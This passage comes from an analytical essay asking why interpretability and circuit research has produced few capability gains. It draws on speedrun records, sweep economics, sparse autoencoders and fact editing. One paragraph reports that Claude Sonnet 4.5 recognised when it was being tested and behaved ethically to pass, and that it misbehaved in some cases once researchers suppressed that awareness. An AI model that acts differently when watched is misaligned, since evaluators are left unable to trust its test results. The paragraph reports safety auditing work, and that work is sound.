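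There is little evidence that either method works at scale. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks from random weights and left adding FoNE to existing large models for later work. Kreitner and colleagues tested only small models. Large models also already encode a lot of information about the numbers that their tokenizers keep whole. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) examined models with 1 to 72 billion weights and could almost always recover a number's exact value from its embedding.

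For those numbers, clock hands would probably add little. Longer numbers are different because the tokenizer splits them before they reach the network, and training does not change the tokenizer. The same distinction helps explain why short convolutions still helped in long training runs while some mimetic initializations did not. A convolution adds a connection that training could not have created, whereas a mimetic initialization only changes the weights' starting values.

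### When the visible structure is a by-product

A pattern in a trained network may not be the reason the network works. The clock hands show how hard this is to judge. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined how three kinds of language model represent the numbers from 0 to 999: a transformer, an LSTM and Gated DeltaNet. All three showed strong signs of periods of 2, 5 and 10, but so did a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no network. The study also proved that embeddings can have a strong period-10 signal and still be so noisy that a simple classifier reading off the last digit does little better than guessing. An engineer who only looked for the signal therefore couldn't tell whether the network had learned anything useful.

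People have made a more serious mistake about neurons in image classifiers. A class-selective neuron responds strongly to one category of image, such as dogs, and weakly to others. Researchers like these neurons because they are easy to interpret, and a good classifier would seem to need them.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing how selective the neurons became during training. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

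(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average response to its favourite category and r its average response to the others. The result is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to everything and 1 for a neuron that responds to one category only. They then added this measure to the loss, with a setting that either rewarded or penalised selectivity.

On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing the average selectivity of an 18-layer network from 0.35 to 0.22 raised its accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a strong setting reduced it to about 25 per cent. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy. They also checked that the same selectivity had not shifted to combinations of neurons.

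An engineer who had seen these neurons in a good classifier and tried to build in more of them would have made it worse. But Leavitt and Morcos improved a network by reducing the selectivity that training had given it, which is some evidence against the view that training already finds whatever is useful. The networks and datasets were small, though, and only one of the combinations they tested clearly improved.

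If selectivity is harmful, it is odd that networks develop it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues followed 50-layer networks as they trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the data and then fell most of the way back. Suppressing it from the start damaged learning, while suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective neurons in those layers are leftovers from early training. The last layers stayed selective, which was necessary for identifying the category.

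Nobody could have told from the finished network alone that these neurons used to matter. Biderman and colleagues use this case to criticise interpretability in general. They call most of the field's work "fundamentally descriptive", because it shows what a model computes but doesn't explain why the model came to compute it that way or how to make another model do the same. They add that most circuit studies examine only one model, often at a single point in its training.

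The criticism is fair, and it may explain why researchers have used so few circuits to design networks. Someone who wants to build in a mechanism needs to know whether the network depends on it, when in training it matters, and whether training would have produced it anyway. Tracing the circuit in a finished model and ablating it answers only some of these questions.

Even induction heads look less permanent than they did in 2022. Biderman and colleagues cite later research in which in-context learning appeared early in training and then faded, and in which language models relied less on induction heads for a task once they had memorised it. They also describe a more useful kind of experiment, in which researchers noticed that a language model suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before its grammar improved. By changing when that representation appeared,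 they confirmed that it led to the improvement. A developer could use such knowledge to decide what to change during training.

### Circuits that show what went wrong

Researchers mostly trace circuits for things that models already do well, such as copying or simple addition, because a patching experiment needs a behaviour to restore. Their findings are therefore likely to repeat what training has already learned. Tracing the circuit behind a mistake would be more useful, since it could show what training failed to find.

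*Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied prompts that require recalling two facts in sequence. To complete "The capital of the country where Chopin was born is", a model has to identify Poland and then look up its capital. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, and each has its own weights. If the model identifies Poland in a late layer, the layers that could have supplied the capital may already have run.

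The researchers tested this idea by back-patching. They took the activations at one token from a later layer, inserted them at an earlier layer, and let the network continue. This corrected some wrong answers without changing weights or giving the model new facts. They tried it at the end of the phrase that identifies the country and at the last token of the prompt. In Llama models, it worked more often at the last token. In Llama 2 13B, the most successful repairs at the last token took activations from the upper layers. Those at the end of the phrase took them from lower layers, where the model was still working out the first fact.

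In these cases, training had given the model the facts but arranged the computation poorly, so the model reached one of them too late. This is an exception to the redundancy argument, but it isn't yet a capability gain, because running layers twice takes extra compute. The researchers also counted a repair as successful if at least one choice of layers gave the right answer, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which choice to make.

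A simpler fix is to have the model write "Poland" before it answers. The word then goes through every layer, so the early layers get another chance to supply the capital. This is the most useful remedy, and developers were already getting models to write out intermediate steps before anyone described the fault, because it gave better answers. The circuit research helps explain why it works and suggests other designs, such as a network that repeats some of its layers.

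### When people are the ones who learn

Training may find things that people don't yet know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that corresponded to chess concepts, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the program. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better the second time, but with so few players, some of the improvement could have come from practice.

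Understanding AlphaZero's internals improved others' play but not its own, because AlphaZero was already playing those moves. The weaker program that learned the concepts was an earlier stage of AlphaZero, so it would have learned them from more games anyway. The grandmasters had more to gain because they can't play millions of games against themselves.

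## Is trying things cheaper than understanding them?

A developer who wants a better network needs to know whether a change works, but not why. Developers usually find out through an empirical sweep, in which they train many variants of a model and keep whichever scores best. They test each change on a small model first, because small models cost little to train. Most changes fail. They retest the others on larger models, and the few that keep lowering the loss go into the next big model. If a sweep finds improvements for less money than tracing a circuit would cost, developers have little reason to trace circuits, even ones that would have led them to the same improvements.

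### A standard part that nobody could explain

Many open language models now use a kind of perceptron that came out of a sweep. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared eight designs. An ordinary perceptron multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix:

output = max(0, x·W₁) · W₂

A gated perceptron computes two lists of numbers from x and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one list controls how much of the other gets through:

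output = (f(x·W) ⊗ x·V) · W₂

The gated designs differ only in f. SwiGLU, now the most widely used, has f(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). A gate needs a third matrix, so Shazeer made the middle of the perceptron a third narrower to keep the number of weights and computations the same. He trained each design once at full length, and four times for an eighth as long to see how much the results varied by chance. These are some of the losses:

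| Design | After 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ReLU) | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| Ordinary, smoother function (GELU) | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Original gate (GLU) | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 | 1.633 |

The short runs typically varied by about 0.005, so the advantage of the best gates was far too large to be luck. All five gated designs also ranked in the same order in the long runs as in the short ones. Small differences were less reliable. GELU was 0.014 ahead of ReLU in the short runs and very slightly behind it at the end of the long ones.

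Shazeer concluded: "We offer no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work." He credited "divine benevolence".

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation six years later. It analysed how fast a two-layer network learns, using a table with a row and a column for every training example. Each entry measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. Multiplying a vector by this table stretches it more in some directions than in others, and the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest is the table's condition number, κ. After t training steps, the loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times its starting value, so a tenfold reduction is guaranteed after about 230 steps if κ is 100 and after 22 if κ is 10. The paper proved that, for n random examples of d numbers each, gating lowers κ from the order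 of n/d to the order of n/d².

They also found that gated and ordinary networks with the same training loss do about equally well on new data, so the gate mainly speeds up learning. That is useful to know, but developers had benefited from the gate for years without knowing this. The finding is also a general insight into training that didn't require tracing a circuit.

### What won the NanoGPT speedrun

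Companies rarely publish their failed experiments or say where their ideas came from. The best substitute for that information is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model the size of GPT-2 small to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, during which the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

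METR sorted the records by originality, with help from an AI model. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or switching to a new software library, produced about a 21-fold speedup, compared with 31-fold for all changes together. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers and libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas they adapted made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas they invented for the speedrun another 1.6 times. Inventions became more common later, once contestants had used up the known ideas.

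This sorting doesn't show how often anyone looked inside the model. *Modded-NanoGPT*, the competition's official page, describes the 40 improvements made up to October 2025, and they came from roughly four kinds of work:

| Origin of the change | Example | Record before and after (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a setting | Halving the cap on the model's output scores | 3.57 → 3.40 |
| Software engineering | Installing a newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 → 12.0 |
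| General insight | The Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 |
| Inspecting the model | Mixing each token with the one before it | 2.565 → 2.547 |

The categories overlap. Muon's central operation came from a theoretical paper, but its designers chose many of the details by experiment in a similar competition for image classifiers.

At least four of the 40 improvements involved examining what parts of the model were doing. A contestant who posts as classiclarryd made three of them and described them in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Classiclarryd noticed that several attention heads usually end up attending only to the previous token, which is the first step of an induction circuit. Attention uses a lot of computation to do that, so classiclarryd let each token's vector take in some of its predecessor's directly. On average, the model learned to add about 7 per cent of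 it. This change saved about one second and is close to the smeared key of Olsson and colleagues. But short convolutions, which can also mix in the previous token, had been public for four years by then, so someone would probably have found the improvement without knowing about the circuit.

Another improvement came after classiclarryd studied how the model could perfectly predict an odd web address the second time it appeared. This gave classiclarryd an idea of what the last layer was doing, and the resulting change let that layer look further back after training. The third improvement let each attention head switch itself off, which made the heads attend less to the first token. The fourth came from a different contestant, who ablated the perceptrons one at a time and removed the least important.

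Together these four records cut the training time by less than 4 per cent, while all 40 cut it by 95 per cent. That comparison understates the value of inspection, because the easy gains came first, and the record was already down to 2.82 minutes when the earliest of the four was set in August 2025. These four account for about a fifth of the speedup from the 14 records set between then and October, though one of them also included faster data loading. Other contestants may have looked inside the model without mentioning it.

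Inspection can take very little effort when it is part of a sweep. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students set a record in May 2026 after dozens of failed experiments. They gave each idea one training run, which eliminated about a third of them, and gave the rest eight. The idea that worked starts from the observation that an attention head's output partly repeats information about the current token that the residual stream already contains. Subtracting all of the repeated part in three layers left the loss at 3.2816, just short of the target. The students then let each head learn how much to subtract.

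The learned amounts ranged from 8 to 96 per cent, with no sign that deeper layers needed more. So the students extended the change to six layers, which let them train for 1,410 steps instead of 1,440 and saved 0.6 seconds. One layer had learned the smallest amounts, and they took this as a sign that it didn't need the change, but leaving it out brought no improvement. In both cases, they needed another training run to find out whether they had read the numbers correctly.

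### When does understanding pay for itself?

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each trial costs $100 and one in 1,000 succeeds, so a success costs $100,000. Understanding the network costs $500,000 once and raises the success rate to one in 20, after which a success costs $2,000. Six successes by blind search cost $600,000, and six with understanding cost $512,000. Five cost $500,000 and $510,000, so understanding pays only from the sixth success onwards. In general, it pays once the number of successes, n, satisfies

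n > U / (c/p − c/q)

where U is the cost of understanding, c is the cost of a trial, and p and q are the success rates without and with understanding. The result changes completely if trials are expensive:

| | Trials at $100 | Trials at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each success by blind search | $100,000 | $100 million |
| First success with understanding | $502,000 | $2.5 million |
| Each later success with understanding | $2,000 | $2 million |
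| Understanding pays from | the sixth success | the first success |

One of Allen-Zhu's runs with 8 billion weights cost about $100,000, whereas a speedrun trial costs a few dollars. If the results of cheap trials predict the results of expensive ones, a developer can test 1,000 ideas on small models and pay for one large run to confirm the best one.

In the speedrun, speedups found on small models have carried over quite well to somewhat larger ones. By January 2025, contestants had made training a model with 124 million weights about 15 times as fast. The organiser then scaled the recipe up to 350 million weights, and it reached that size's target in 29.3 minutes instead of 5.8 hours, about 12 times as fast. An earlier version, about three and a half times as fast on the small model, cut the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 on a benchmark from $576 to $233. *Measuring the dark energy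 of AI progress* (2026), an analysis by Hans Gundlach, also finds similar gains at different sizes, though slightly larger ones in small models. Gundlach warns that some tricks may work only at one scale.

The largest model in these comparisons has 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Over wider ranges of scale, small trials have both overstated and understated the benefits of a change. The advantage of newer optimizers shrank as models grew, and the benefit of Canon layers didn't show up in academic-sized runs.

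Even with a fairly good cheap test, trying things can cost more than understanding them. Suppose again that one of 1,000 ideas works, and that the $100 test always detects a real improvement but also passes 5 per cent of useless ideas. About 51 ideas pass, and confirming each of them in a $100,000 run brings the cost of one success to $5.2 million. With understanding, a developer needs to test only 20 ideas, of which about two pass, and the total is roughly $700,000, including the original $500,000. Repeating the cheap test can weed out useless ideas that passed because of random noise, but not those that passed because they help small models and not large ones.

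If research on circuits has produced few gains because trying things takes less work than understanding them, then understanding should contribute least where trials are easy to run and give reliable results. The speedrun fits this prediction. Understanding should contribute most to large models whose behaviour can't be predicted from small ones, but this is hard to check because the companies that train those models seldom say how they chose a design.

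### Few people have looked for improvements

Circuits might also go unused because few of the people who study them are trying to make models more capable. In 2023, AI safety researchers debated whether publishing interpretability work would speed up AI development. Some argued that people are unlikely to improve training by accident, since it is hard and many others are trying to do it on purpose. Others replied that anyone in a hurry to build powerful AI would be glad to hire the leading interpretability researchers.

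Academic researchers also have little incentive to work on applications. Orgad and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers can publish a method because it is new, without showing that it is useful. Reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on an established benchmark, but interpretability has no equally clear measure of success. A researcher who spends six months turning a known circuit into a faster layer may therefore get less credit than one who spends them tracing another circuit. Developers want decisive evidence that an interpretability method beats the alternatives for little extra effort, and Orgad and colleagues say that no such evidence exists for many lines of research.

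A shortage of effort doesn't show that the knowledge is useless. One way to distinguish neglect from uselessness is to see what happens when people who care about performance, and get quick feedback on it, look inside a model. The later speedrun records are a small test of this. At the time, classiclarryd didn't work in AI and had been studying language models in spare time for six months, yet found three improvements partly by inspecting the model. That favours neglect as the explanation. But each improvement saved a few seconds at most, and only the mixing of neighbouring tokens drew on a known part of a circuit.

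AI companies could pay interpretability researchers to look for better designs. If they mostly don't, it may be because they expect better results from spending the same money on sweeps.

### What changes when AI agents run the experiments

Until recently, a sweep needed people to write the code, start the runs and read the results. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce past speedrun records. Agents built on R1 and o3-mini, leading models at the time, struggled to match the human speedups even when given a detailed explanation of each code change.

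By March 2026, four official records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents, *Aster* (2026), cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds by improving how the program moved data in memory and removing repeated calculations. METR judged all four contributions shallow or moderate, but not clearly different from recent human ones.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a much larger attempt. For two weeks, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on a version of the competition in which contestants try to reach the target in the fewest steps by changing only the optimizer and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, averaging 1.4 chip-hours each, or around $5 per run at typical rental prices. They reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. They were very good at tuning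 settings and combining known methods. But when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, none improved on the baseline. People also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

Agents have also become better at choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems and the same computing budgets. One agent wrote the code, so the test measured only how well each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them. The best human attempts would have needed 2.3 times the computing budget to match the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. The models' efficiency in using compute has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The progress came from shallow and moderate optimization, not novel ideas, and the problems had answers that were easy to check.

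Inside companies, agents already do much of the routine work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company uses its models to speed up its own research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) summarises the result as more than three days of research output from agents for each day of human work. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but available compute also grew, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help. But agents were also doing more of the work of monitoring and troubleshooting research runs, which makes large sweeps tedious for people.

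All this seems to favour sweeps. An agent with good judgement about experiments also raises the success rate of blind search, so understanding has less to add. If the 2.3-fold advantage applied to the example with $100 trials, a success by blind search would cost about $43,000 instead of $100,000, and understanding would pay for itself only from the thirteenth success.

But agents should make interpretability cheaper too, because ablation and patching need only short programs and no training runs. Suppose agents cut the cost of understanding from $500,000 to $50,000. With $100 trials and the original success rates, understanding would pay for itself by the first success. If agents also cut the cost of a trial to $10, the break-even point would return to the sixth success, because only the ratio of the two costs matters.

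As agents get cheaper, the cost of understanding large models will probably fall more than the cost of trying things on them. Most of the cost of a large training run is compute, which costs the same whether a person or an agent starts the run. Interpretability has mostly required researchers' time, which agents can replace. For small models, the balance should stay about where it was. The main doubt is whether agents can do interpretability well. They do best when a result is easy to check, and a lower loss is much easier to check than an explanation. Patching measures how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for, but a person still has to judge whether the explanation is right.

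### How sweeps go wrong

A sweep saves money only if its results are correct, and it can go wrong even in a competition with strict rules. In the speedrun, the loss varies by about 0.0014 between runs of the same program. If developers average n runs of each of two versions, the uncertainty in the difference is

0.0014 · √(2/n)

It takes about 35 runs of each version for a true improvement of 0.001 to be three times this uncertainty. Those 70 runs cost $350 at $5 each but $7 million at $100,000 each, so developers of large models usually have to decide based on one or two runs.

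Trials can also mislead when the methods being compared aren't equally well tuned. The Yale students found that a replacement for part of the speedrun program had to beat a version that experts had adjusted for months, whereas an addition had no tuned component to beat. A good replacement can look bad until someone retunes the settings around it. Prime Intellect's agents often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting basic settings such as the step size, and gave up on promising methods too early. They dropped one called SOAP in the first round, but it later became part of the record-setting programs. It is also common for a method to look too good because the one it is compared with is badly tuned. For example, a badly tuned AdamW made rival optimizers look up to twice as fast.

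The agents also kept adding components without checking whether the old ones still helped. Removing parts and readjusting the rest improved the best program by about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

Some errors come from the code rather than the statistics. The speedrun's organiser changed two constants while retiming an old record. Later entries changed only the software engineering, so the rules exempted them from statistical tests, and up to four records in a row probably missed the target loss before anyone noticed. In another case, a setting had no effect in the compiled program for months, until an AI agent found the bug. Anyone who varied that setting in the meantime would have concluded that it didn't matter.

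Better sweeps can fix most of these problems. Developers can repeat runs, retune the baseline and test what happens when they remove parts, without knowing why anything works. It is harder to tell whether a gain will last at a size where they can afford only one run. An explanation could have helped with HybridNorm, the design that broke down at 3 billion weights. Developers might have avoided the failed runs by applying what researchers already knew about runaway activations, although researchers didn't need to trace circuits to learn it.

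## Is the understanding too incomplete to build with?

Studying circuits may have led to few improvements because researchers don't yet understand them well enough. If so, the knowledge is too shallow to help make models more capable or safer, and the gains will come when it gets deeper.

### Why the gains might wait for a threshold

In the 2023 forum debate about publishing interpretability research, one participant argued that the field had barely affected capabilities because it wasn't good yet. With a good tool, someone could work out how the Go program AlphaGo chooses its moves, rewrite the algorithm by hand in an ordinary programming language, and throw the network away. The participant expected understanding of that quality to make systems much more capable. Tools that fell far short of it wouldn't help much with safety either, because making a network safer and making it stronger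 both depend on knowing how it works.

Nate Soares guessed in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if it ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, researchers would come across serious capability improvements first. He wanted them to start working in private before they did.

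Steady progress in understanding networks could produce almost nothing useful for years, then large gains in a short time. Suppose a network's algorithm has 50 steps, and a handwritten version works only if every step is right. If a researcher has a 90 per cent chance of understanding each step, the chance that the whole version works is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 60 per cent.

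This explanation applies only to changes that require understanding the whole algorithm. Designing a smeared key requires only one fact about one circuit. The participant who brought up AlphaGo also thought that the ability to improve a network was roughly proportional to how well it was understood, so partial understanding would bring small gains. A commenter under Soares's post expected interpretability tools to improve the way early cars did, through thousands of minor changes by the people using them. A few small gains along the way would fit either view better than the idea that understanding helps only after it passes a strict threshold.

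### How reliable are the circuits?

A circuit can pass the usual ablation tests and still be a poor guide for an engineer. Li and Subramani (2026) tested two further properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. A circuit is consistent if the model uses mostly the same parts for every example of a task, and specific if it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

They tested five language models with 2 to 4 billion weights on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they picked out the most important 10 per cent of the model's parts. Patching every part separately would have taken too long, so they used two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate every part's individual effect at once. A task's circuit was the set of parts picked out in at least half of its examples. They then removed each circuit and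 compared the damage to its own task with the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits.

| Parts of the circuit | Method | Share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and perceptrons | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and perceptrons | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
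| Individual neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Individual neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and perceptrons were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. For example, removing the circuit for Boolean logic could hurt addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but changed from one example to the next. The results also depended heavily on the method. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined heads and perceptrons, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56 per cent.

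These estimates are automatic, so they don't discredit circuits that people have traced by hand and tested in several ways, such as induction heads. Overlap between tasks isn't necessarily a fault either. Li and Subramani suggest that networks may reuse general-purpose parts, and an engineer might prefer to improve a part that every task uses. But an engineer who wanted to fix one ability without affecting others would usually get little help from a circuit of heads and perceptrons. Addition was an exception, because removing the parts that were in its circuit but not in another task's reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

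Barez and colleagues describe further limits in their survey. Most circuit-tracing methods explain how a model chose a single token, whereas a model that reasons or uses tools may produce thousands of tokens before it finishes. Many current models also replace each perceptron with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Patching one layer of such a model can change which experts the later layers use, which makes it hard to tell what the patch itself did. Some models have 256 or more experts in a layer, which also creates far more possible paths to search.

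The survey describes these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. Because of them, researchers currently know less about the models developers most want to improve than about any others.

### The record of sparse autoencoders

The field's biggest attempt to get past these limits was the sparse autoencoder. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts by rewriting a vector of activations x as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilding the original vector from the list:

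z = f(x·W₁ + b₁)

x̂ = z·W₂ + b₂

The function f sets small values to zero. Researchers train the autoencoder to minimise the error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty for each feature that isn't zero. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might stand for baseball and another for legal language.

The features that sparse autoencoders find can't be checked against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of those. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data made from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the known features.

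Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders, though imperfect, could be useful for a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported using the autoencoders' features to detect prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe was almost perfect, even on prompts that disguised the request with unfamiliar tricks. No single feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

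A linear probe trained on the rebuilt vectors x̂ instead of the originals also did worse, so the autoencoder had probably lost information that mattered for the task. The features did help the team notice that their harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, for example with brackets at the end, which a classifier could have exploited. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods were about as good at exposing such problems. Smith and colleagues made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they kept using them as one tool among several. One reader objected that there had never been much reason to expect any kind of interpretability to help with this task.

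The results for steering were no better. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, work a given concept into their answers. Potts, who defends interpretability's record, was one of the researchers. The team used 500 concepts and had another language model give each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

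Difference in means, the simplest interpretability method in the comparison, averages the model's activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It then adds the result to the activations while the model writes. Steering with a sparse autoencoder adds a feature's direction instead. Wu and colleagues also tested how well some of the methods detect a concept in a text, measured as the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

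| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Representation fine-tuning, one direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

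Prompting's lead over sparse autoencoders was much bigger on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, while sparse autoencoders scored under 0.2 on both. If this trend continues, better models will have even less need for this kind of steering, because they are better at doing what people ask.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels were partly to blame. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled features by matching them to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the best matches and chose a suitable steering strength for each. On several of the sites' topics, these features steered the larger model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

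The comparison with LoRA favors sparse autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's original score instead of retraining it on their new labels. Those labels were simpler, and prompting also did better with them. The result still shows that AxBench underestimated what sparse autoencoders can do. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with features in working products, because they regard it as a controlled way of damaging the model.

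### The turn to practical problems

Later in 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on specific safety problems instead, using a measurable task to check progress on each. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations. The researchers later thought this had taught them little, because they couldn't say what a lower reconstruction error would let anyone do.

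Their main example of the new approach is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in this model, but the model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

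The audit counts against the strict threshold view, at least for safety. The researchers repaired a test that had stopped working, even though they had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model. The audit also weakens the claim that safety and capability benefits come together, since subtracting the direction made the model easier to assess but no more capable. Short convolutions, by contrast, improved capability with no obvious benefit for safety.

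The Google DeepMind team doesn't think complete reverse-engineering is impossible, and calls it one bet among several. The team doubts this bet because of much the same limits that Barez and colleagues describe, and because networks tend to repair themselves when a researcher disables a part.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Correct knowledge of a circuit might still be the wrong kind to build with. The best evidence comes from attempts to change a single fact a model has learned.

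ROME, a method from 2022, first finds where a fact seems to be stored. Given the prompt "The Louvre is in", the researcher adds noise to the input until the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores the original output of one perceptron at a time. The perceptron that does most to bring back "Paris" is the one to edit. ROME changes its second matrix of weights by adding the product of two vectors:

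W → W + u·vᵀ

For any input x, this adds u to the matrix's output, scaled by the overlap between v and x. If v matches the input that represents the Louvre and u points towards "Rome", the model will now place the Louvre in Rome. But other inputs also overlap somewhat with v, so the edit can disturb unrelated facts.

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that where a fact seemed to be stored did not predict which layer was best to edit. One likely reason is that every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so an edit to a different layer can add the new answer just as well. Locating a fact shows which perceptron normally supplies it, but an editor needs to know where a change will have the intended effect and no others.

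Later work has improved the editing methods without really overturning this. According to Barez and colleagues, ROME and its successor MEMIT substantially damaged models' general abilities, and newer methods such as AlphaEdit (2025) and CrispEdit (2026) have largely reduced that damage while making the edits more effective. They credit the improvement to findings about how activations represent knowledge in regions that a few directions can describe. So looking inside the network did help, but more by revealing the geometry of the activations than by locating the fact.

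Even a perfect edit would be a narrow gain. It can update one outdated fact with much less compute than retraining, but it doesn't help the model learn or reason.

### Could there be no short explanation to find?

The threshold view assumes that a deeper explanation exists and that researchers could eventually reach it. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt this. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller and more efficient. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

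A short explanation could cover the typical cases, but Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that much of a model's complexity handles exceptions, and that an explanation without them will fail where mistakes are most dangerous. They compare AI research to weather forecasting, which doesn't follow individual molecules, and recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead of tracing circuits.

This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model. It explains the lack of capability gains less well, because engineers improve models one part at a time. A model may need terabytes for all the facts and exceptions it has learned and still copy text by a method that can be described in three sentences. The textbook account of induction heads is incomplete, but it was enough to design a working layer.

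Another reply, from advocates of the pragmatic approach, is that an incomplete explanation can be good enough for a particular purpose. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably accept this, since they favour methods that adjust a model's activations without a full account of its circuits. They differ from the Google DeepMind team over how much effort the more ambitious goal still deserves.

An explanation also doesn't have to be short enough for a person to hold in mind if AI agents are going to use it. An agent could work with a description thousands of pages long and look up the relevant part. But Barez and colleagues report that current tools for looking inside models give no clear advantage to agents that study how other models behave. They add that some of a network's concepts may have no accurate description in human language, which would be a harder problem than length.

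### What partial understanding can already do

If understanding a network improves its capabilities only past some threshold, shallow knowledge should be useless in practice. Representation fine-tuning is one test of this. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while representation fine-tuning keeps them fixed and learns a small change to the activations. It relies on the finding that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space, a regularity that can be used without identifying a circuit.

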